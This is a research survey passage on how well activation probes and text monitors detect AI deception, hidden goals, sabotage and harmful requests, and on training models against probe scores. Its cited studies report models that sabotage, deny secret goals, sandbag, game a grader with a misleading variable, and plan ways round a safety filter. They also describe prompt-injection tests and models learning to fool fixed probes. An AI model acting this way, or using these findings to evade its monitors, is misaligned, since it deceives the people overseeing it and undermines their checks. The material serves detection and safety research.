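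Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a description separates true claims from false ones, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and conversations with real users. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate description, and the score was the rebuilt activation's similarity to the real one. The verbaliser's description, which Denamganaï assumed to be true, outscored descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

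The original text did much worse against copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". It won only 60.2% of these comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% expected by chance. A one-word edit moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction already missed the real activation by 22 degrees, so a single false claim barely affects the training objective. The test covers one small model and about 35 conversations, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation. It doesn't measure the accuracy of claims about plans or motives, but it gives no reason to trust them more.

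### Do probe scores help a text monitor?

To test whether a probe adds anything to a text monitor, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measure the *black-to-white performance boost*, how much the monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores. Comparing the probe with the monitor wouldn't show this, because both may catch the same cases. If the monitor's AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the boost is 0.02. According to Denamganaï's summary of their results, the boost from deception probes was weak. It was negative on the one dataset where the visible text is enough to tell whether the statement is true.

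Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report stronger results with more training data and larger probes in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. In nearly all of them, the label follows from the text or from common knowledge, as when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. They then tested whether probes trained on these easy labels work in harder settings.

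One setting was SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also has instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the model had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers in turn, and used the difference between the probe's scores on the two answers to judge whether "No" was a lie.

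The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. In BashArena, a second set of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much larger when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that limit, a probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

That comparison favours the probe because the agent had received the secret instructions, while the text monitors received neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from text that the monitors did not receive. Several leading commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so a stronger text monitor may be possible.

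### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* tests hidden belief most directly with models fine-tuned to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. Two such models deny the same goal, but only the one that has it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the models' reasoning, which left transcripts of the same form, so a text scorer that didn't know which model had written a denial could only guess whether it was a lie. Their probe, which read each model's own activations, had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

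Two fine-tuned networks can differ in more than their beliefs, so the probe might respond to some other difference. A second test rules this out by comparing a single model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks. Across eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one. The questions differ in this test, so the probe might instead respond to how familiar a goal is. The two results together are harder to explain without some representation of the hidden goal.

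However, a monitor had already caught all of these lies by reading the model's written reasoning. The researchers kept only the lies it flagged, then removed the reasoning. The experiment shows that probes can detect these lies without the reasoning, which would be useful if models stopped writing it down. It doesn't show that probes can detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal either.

A simpler method did about as well as the probe. For each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting deception and denying it. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. With access to the model's output probabilities, a reader may not need its hidden layers for this task. Users still couldn't tell honest denials from deceptive ones, because the model's printed answer can be "Yes"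 in both cases.

### An auditing agent does better with text

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open-ended task, in which the investigator doesn't know what to look for. It used 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They combine each behaviour with two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

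Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Each condition had 16 runs per model.

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The model continues raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
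| The model continues an answer with a supplied opening, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Tools that read activations helped on some models, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty made the investigator perform worse.

Some of these failures came from the investigator agent rather than from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion. The comparison was also uneven, because the sparse autoencoder and other activation-reading tools used 50 generic prompts, while the best text tools generated varied prompts and accepted hints from the agent.

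### What the text leaves open

These studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. A useful rule from Denamganaï is that a monitor reading both the transcript and the activations can outperform an ideal transcript reader only on questions the transcript leaves open. On other questions, a probe can only make the transcript easier to interpret.

The results fit this fairly well. Sabotage consists of actions that appear in the transcript, and the best text monitor's AUROC was within about a point of the best probe's. When the denials were identical, the text could not show which were deceptive, but the probe did very well. In *AuditBench*, a flattering model flatters people in ordinary conversation, so chatting with it is enough to detect the flattery.

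An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same division within one experiment. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Its text therefore showed the behaviour but not the reason for it. With descriptions of the model's activations, an auditing agent could discover that the model internally represented its behaviour as exploiting documented biases, even without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. However, the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found.

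### How the test models were made

How researchers hide a behaviour also affects how easily others find it. Half of the *AuditBench* models learned their hidden behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from conversations that demonstrate it. Among models with the weaker training against confessions, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on those trained on conversations. Stronger training against confessions removed the benefit, and the tools often made the investigator worse.

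The success of text tools also depended on the training method. The best one succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker concealment, but its advantage largely disappeared on demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment. Training on documents may give the model an explicit description of its own behaviour that many tools can bring out, while demonstrations may teach only the behaviour itself. The Haiku model with the chocolate recipes also learned from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model whose behaviour arose by accident.

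A test model may not believe what its makers intended. As Denamganaï reports, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models used to test lie detectors don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model doesn't represent itself as having a goal, its denial of that goal isn't a lie, and a good lie detector shouldn't flag it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer this explanation for their worst result, in which the probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 when they placed an example of the behaviour in the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but without other evidence of the belief, it could be used to excuse almost any missed lie.

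Another of their models promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model represents the goal only when it is about to act on it. If so, an audit that never creates that situation would find no sign of the goal in the activations either.

### Better questions

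A gain credited to internal features can also come from asking the model better questions. In *AuditBench*, the three text tools gave no advantage when the investigator wrote its own prompts, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, about the same as for chat. They became the best tools when another model generated many varied prompts. The probes in *Telling FIBS* also depend on a follow-up question, which may activate a belief that wasn't active before. The model's own answer probabilities also gave a strong result, which suggests that the question accounts for much of the probes' success.

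A comparison can measure what activations add only if the text method gets the same questions and the same access to the model. Denamganaï describes a benchmark, Pando, that controls for this by training some models to explain themselves faithfully and others not to. Reading a model's activations adds little if the model explains itself faithfully.

A model asked afterwards whether a conversation was a test can lie, or it can look back over the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they describe activations from when the model was writing, so nobody has to ask the model a question.

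### Does an active feature show intent?

A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the model is reading about deception or has noticed that an action would look deceptive, neither of which amounts to an intention to deceive. In one of Anthropic's cases, for example, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features reflected the evasion of a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong.

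To test whether a feature affects what the model does, researchers usually add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and let the model continue. Anthropic did this with a feature for unsafe and risky code, which had been active while the model searched for login credentials. Subtracting it made the model pursue its task by ordinary means, and adding it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. The feature therefore influences behaviour, but a high value can act as a warning to the model, so a monitor that treated it as a measure of bad intent would sometimes score safer behaviour as worse.

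Suppressing representations of being tested had a clearer effect, making the model misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. Random directions had weaker effects or none distinguishable from noise, so recognising tests probably improved the model's behaviour somewhat. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a text description of a model's internal activation by editing it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more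 often, and more often than with a random change of the same kind. This suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer, at least in an artificial task where its behaviour was otherwise brittle.

In the most striking case of unwritten reasoning, Mythos Preview received a task during training with instructions not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to one and to misleading it. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote.

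## What do detectors trained on internal features miss?

Probes learn from labelled examples, so they can mistake something that often accompanies harm for harm itself. In most collections, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in topic, phrasing and tone, and a probe may learn any of these differences instead. Text scorers can make the same kind of mistake, treating an apology as a sign of safety because the two often occur together in training data.

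### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A security team may need to analyse the same malware that a criminal wants to deploy. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones like these. Language models wrote pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The main test set, Twin-70, has 70 requests of each kind.

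Schwarz trained the probes on a much broader contrast. For each of five open models, Schwarz computed a difference of means between 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and to set the cutoff so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. The broad test used more AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words. Schwarz then applied the same probes and cutoffs to Twin-70.

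| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

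The same cutoffs blocked at most 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts. A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would therefore have approved a filter that blocks most legitimate work on sensitive topics.

Other kinds of probe made the opposite error and missed many harmful requests. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same broad data. These probes blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests in Twin-70 but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

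### Why correct ranking may not give a usable cutoff

The harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. A filter can't use this comparison, because it receives one request at a time and has to compare that request's score with a fixed cutoff.

Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 in a pair about malware, 6 and 4 in a pair about fraud, and 3 and 1 in a pair about shoplifting. The probe ranks every pair correctly. But a cutoff of 2, which catches all three harmful requests, also blocks two of the three legitimate ones. A cutoff of 8 blocks no legitimate requests but misses two harmful ones. A cutoff of 5 blocks one legitimate request and misses one harmful one. The two error rates average one third at all three cutoffs, and no other cutoff does better. The AUROC, which also compares requests from different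 pairs, is 6/9, or 0.67.

Schwarz chose new cutoffs on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested them on the rest. The average error was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the old cutoffs were only part of the problem. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for an "entanglement wall". The two Qwen probes gave mixed results.

### What training on matched pairs recovered

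The activations did contain information that separates the two kinds of request. Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models. On held-out pairs, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and their average error was 4% to 11%. Classifiers trained on Twin-70 also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets, with 120 and 217 pairs. So the original probes failed largely because of what their training examples contrasted.

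Detection also improved with more varied training data, even without matched pairs. Schwarz used about 3,000 requests from 43 categories to fit two methods that also account for how activations vary within each class. With cutoffs set on separate requests from the same collection, these methods caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other sets of pairs, detection fell as low as 56%. Schwarz changed the prompt format and the pooling of tokens along with the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

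Simple text classifiers that used weighted counts of words or short character sequences scored 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test, so a detector can do well on it using surface text alone. On Twin-70 their scores fell to 0.535 to 0.567, close to guessing. The activation probes therefore transferred better than these classifiers, though not well enough to use as a filter.

After training on matched pairs, however, a detector based on word counts scored 0.955, and adding activations to text features did not measurably improve results. The pairs evidently still differ in wording, so matched training may succeed partly because of wording typical of the models that wrote them. An automated judge rated the topic as the same in 93% of pairs but the form of the request as the same in only 72%.

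A modern guard model might do better on these pairs than word counts do. But neither kind of scorer can verify a user's claim to work in incident response. That would require evidence from outside the conversation, such as an authenticated account.

### Phrasing and tone

Phrasing can mislead a probe as much as topic can. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but simple classifiers based on word sequences mostly exceeded 95% too. The probes caught only 0% to 31% of the prompts in HarmBench, a dataset they had not been trained on. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so this result shows that the probes' original cutoffs failed, but not whether the probes could still rank harmful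 prompts above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Schwarz's probes flagged almost none, so how much a probe relies on alarming words depends on how developers build it.

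Tone may explain much of the success of probes for regulatory violations. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a difference-of-means probe on cases from 20 domains, with each case pairing a rule with a scenario. The probe's average AUROC was 0.952. A direction that separates positive from negative movie reviews reached 0.914 on the same cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.955 both without the rule and with a rule from another domain.

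A detector can ignore the rule and still do well on a test if most scenarios sound equally bad under any rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and another to keep them for at least 90 days. Keeping records for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while deleting them after 30 days does the reverse.

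| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original probes | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on this test | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, which receives the rule | 0.54 |
| General-purpose judge, one-word verdict | 0.51 |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.85 |

Text scorers were no better than probes unless they wrote out their reasoning. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not succeed because they apply fixed categories and never receive the rule. In another test, Latent Policy Guard, which does receive the rule, identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, it changed its verdict in only 7% of cases.

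The judge's success shows the task is solvable, but the judge used far more computation and ran on only a fifth of the test. Training on contrasting policies may also help. Jiang and colleagues' text reward model, which was trained this way, often changed its verdict when a policy explicitly allowed the content.

### Learning from a few harmful examples

A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a few confirmed bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples to recognise spam from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's.

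A probe can be trained on a few positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or many more. With five spam emails, balanced training adds five ordinary emails, while imbalanced training adds 1,750. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, where 340 negatives were available. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage nearly disappeared.

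Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by GPT-4o-mini improved the probes about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using synthetic examples to increase the number ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text.

These results show how to make good use of very few examples, but not how many a working monitor needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim set no minimum performance for a reliable probe, and they warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. They kept only cases in which the model knew the right answer, and half of each test set was positive. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Text classifiers face the same shortage of examples, and the study doesn't show which kind of detector works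 better with so few.

### Why a high AUROC does not make a good alarm

AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison between a harmful and a harmless example, but how much harm a detector catches with few false alarms depends mainly on the highest-scoring harmless examples. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless examples score above every harmful one, and the other 94 score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.94, but a cutoff that allows at most five false alarms catches none of the harmful examples.

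In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that used an agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out instructions planted in tool results. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B, and Gao ran each case ten times. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over the separate runs. But with a cutoff designed to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

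The number of chances for an alarm matters as well. If a monitor has a false-positive rate $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts at a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a monitor interrupts 5% of single attempts, and attempts are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of tasks that take ten attempts. A rate measured on single attempts can therefore badly underestimate how often a monitor interrupts a whole task.

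A reliable cutoff also requires enough harmless examples. If a cutoff wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, the probability that 59 independent harmless cases all stay below it is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. Gao's method therefore requires at least 59 harmless cases to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. One of the benchmarks had only 23, so the method set no cutoff.

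Even a well-supported cutoff can fail if the new cases differ from those used to set it. In the test with planted instructions, the main activation probe had a false alarm rate of 18.7% with a cutoff meant to keep it below 10%. A text monitor that used word counts and a 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts had a rate of 20%. At the 5% setting, each detector caught 2 of the 38 cases.

Activations were more useful on the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. A text monitor caught 38% of cases at the 5% setting, an activation probe caught 50%, and a combination of the two caught 64%. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.94. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms at the 10% setting.

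### One harmful case in 1,000

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 exchanges, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

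$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

On a test set where half the examples are harmful, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The calculation uses only the two error rates and the frequency of harm, so it applies equally to detectors that score text and those that use internal features.

Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make 47% of the alarms correct. Checking flagged exchanges with a second detector that has the original error rates would instead raise that share to 89%, but the two detectors together would catch only 81% of the harmful exchanges. The 89% and 81% figures assume that the detectors make independent errors.

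### Harm that the model does not recognise

Suppose a model recommends two medicines without having learned that they are dangerous together. Its activations represent both medicines, so a probe trained on that combination could catch the mistake. A general probe for harm will probably miss it, because the model doesn't connect the combination with danger.

Detectors trained on internal features can miss a model's false beliefs. A model that has learned a wrong date may state it with the same confidence as a correct one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared four main types of error detector on mistakes that a model repeats every time it answers a question. All four did much worse on these than on mistakes that vary from one answer to the next.

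Text scorers can also lack the relevant knowledge, which is one reason reward models sometimes score a convincing error above a correct answer. But a developer can replace a text scorer with a better-informed model or give it access to reference works. A probe on the generating model's activations is limited by what that model has learned. Probing a different network helps only if that network has learned more, and Ashuach and colleagues found that different models often get the same factual questions right and the same ones wrong.

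A probe may also have trouble with some inputs because the model itself does. Kramár and colleagues point out that language models have difficulty with very long texts and multi-turn conversations, so it isn't surprising that probes on their hidden states do too.

### Probes after a model update

Developers often modify a model after training a probe on it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of both models. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. None of the updates used the probes' scores as a training signal.

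Quantisation did little damage to the probes, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% of tests and left it below 0.70 in about one in seven. The effect also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

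A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger loss in detection at a strict cutoff. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median drop in AUROC was 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Retrained probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than removed it. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and learns a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, so the original probe works again. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, though success only required recovering half of the lost AUROC. Probes for harmful prompts and personal data returned almost exactly to their original scores.

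Updating the generating model doesn't change a separate text scorer, so the scorer is easier to reuse than a probe on that model's internal features. It can still become less accurate if the updated model writes differently. A probe on a frozen copy of the model or on a separate network has the same advantage, but it doesn't read the updated model's internal state.

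## Does training on an internal score make a model safer than training on a text score?

Duan's study did not use the probes' scores to update any model, but developers can train a model to lower a detector's score. Fel and colleagues found a large advantage for internal scores over text scores on harmful answers. But one of the two best results came from a reader given only the text, so the advantage may depend little on access to the model's own state.

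### Two ways a score can change a model

Suppose a model answers a request with dangerous instructions 60% of the time and with harmless advice 40% of the time. A detector that reads the model's activations scores the instructions 2 and the advice 0, so the average score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Training can halve this average in two ways. It can make the instructions half as likely, which gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Or it can alter the activations so that the same instructions score 1 instead of 2, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In the second case, users still get dangerous instructions 60% of the time.

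Fel and colleagues separate the two effects in a formula. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a single score $z$, it reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$ given $x$, $\rho$ turns the score into a penalty, and $\omega$ is the average penalty. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers $\omega$. The first term makes answers with a high penalty less likely, and the second lowers a given answer's score by changing the activations behind that answer.

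A text scorer can contribute only the first term. The same is true of a detector on a frozen copy of the model, because training doesn't change the copy. The second term requires a detector on the policy's own activations and training software that backpropagates through the score. If developers read the policy's activations but treat each score as a fixed number, the second term disappears, though the activations may still drift as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

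The second term can improve behaviour too. Later layers use the altered activations to choose the next token, so a change that lowers the score may also change what the model writes.

### Rewarding corrections of invented facts

Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), the method in *Features as Rewards*, uses only the first term. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers to questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. The researchers then trained one probe to locate such claims and a second to predict whether Gemini would find a claim unsupported. The second probe's AUROC was 0.94.

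When the second probe flags a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. In one example, Gemma wrote that Grace Kelly staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor", and the correction was that no such estate existed. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the reply resolves the mistake. Their estimates form the internal part of the reward, and the base model scores two other parts by reading the text. The reward probes use the frozen base model's activations, so their estimates also depend only on the text.

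After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer mistakes in its ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. The last two gains require running the probes whenever somebody uses the model. The policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so its 10-point reduction didn't come from saying less.

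Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with a text scorer for selecting answers. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 replies for each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10 helped to pick the best one. Selection with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the mistakes. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's grading was not, so a text reward model trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

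The study's case is stronger on cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search, but cost about $3,800 using probes, which imitate that kind of text scorer by reading activations.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* relies on the other route, the gradient through the score. At each step, the model writes answers and a probe scores every token's activation. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

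$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

where positive values of $z$ indicate harm. A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, one with a score of −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and anything at or below −1 has no loss. A second loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

The researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct and an "abliterated" version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how much usable help they give with a harmful request.

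When the probe was kept fixed during training, its loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models. A newly trained probe could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones, so the model had learned to lower the old probe's loss while still giving harmful answers. Refitting the probe after every update worked much better. Each refit used the same labelled answers but ran them through the current model, so the probe followed the changes in the activations.

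The table gives average harmfulness on 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set that was not used in training or to choose the final models. The columns for a supplied opening give the results when an attacker wrote the first, compliant words of the answer.

| Training signal | Mistral | Mistral, supplied opening | Llama | Llama, supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
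| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Set of 16 refitted nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

DPO, which does not use activations, reduced harm on direct requests to Mistral but protected much less well against a supplied opening. It did better than the refitted probes in one test, an automated search for text that makes Llama comply. With 750 pairs, DPO scored 0.03 on that test, compared with 0.13 and 0.07 for the two probe methods.

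In a separate comparison on Mistral, which also took general abilities into account, every method used the same labelled pairs. The probe methods balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO with fewer than 5,000 pairs, but DPO roughly caught up at 5,000. An internal score may mainly reduce the number of labels developers need. The methods also used the labels differently, with the probe methods generating new answers throughout training and DPO learning from a fixed set.

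### Training for honesty

The same study trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty. The probes covered 16 layers and were trained on labelled honest and deceptive answers from a collection of instructed lies. Training against a refitted linear probe raised the share of honest answers on the MASK honesty benchmark from 47% to 63%. Training against sets of 16 probes raised it to 70% with nonlinear probes and 75% with linear ones. The model's general abilities stayed close to their original level.

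The improved answers were coherent. For example, the original model obeyed a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed and invented whistleblowers to support the claim. The trained model said the animal was real and described the fossil evidence.

These figures probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version of each model from the training run and to test it. Even so, a rise from 47% to 75% is too large to attribute to that choice alone.

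The honesty experiment doesn't include a model trained on a text score. That comparison would matter most, because honesty depends partly on what the model believes, which a single answer may not show. A text reward could approximate that belief by asking the model in a neutral setting, then penalise answers that contradict it under pressure, as MASK does. Without such a baseline, the experiment shows that training on an internal score can improve honesty, but not that it does so better than training on a text score.

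### Recipes instead of refusals

Training against the harmfulness probes rarely taught the models to refuse. At the selected points in training, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. In one case, the trained Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" can be a tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. StrongREJECT can give all of these a low score because none helps the user cause harm. A probe penalises harmful content without specifying what a good response should contain, so the model may replace a harmful answer with a useless or confusing one. With a clear refusal, the user would at least know that the model had understood the request and declined it.

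*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that the models refused at most 6% of safe prompts from XSTest. But when Fel and colleagues ran the method themselves, the models answered only 36% to 52% of such prompts by the fiftieth update. The two studies evaluated different points in training, which may explain much of the gap. Their measures may also differ, since a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor an answer.

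The safety gains were also fragile. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its original safety training intact, stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may override the small update they added to the abliterated model. They did not repeat the test on the DPO models, so the fragility may not be caused by training on an internal score.

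### Text feedback and internal feedback on the same models

Fel and colleagues compared text feedback with three kinds of internal feedback, using the same two models and set of harmful prompts. For the text feedback, a fixed StrongREJECT judge scored answers sampled from the model. In DPO, the judge's scores determined which of two answers to prefer. In RAFT, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned to imitate the least harmful one.

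One internal method was the refitted probe with a gradient through its score. The other two used a difference of means between harmful and safe answers as a reward, with no gradient through the activations. One computed this direction on the current policy, updating it as the policy changed, and the other computed it on a frozen copy. Both rewards penalise each token for the harm that follows:

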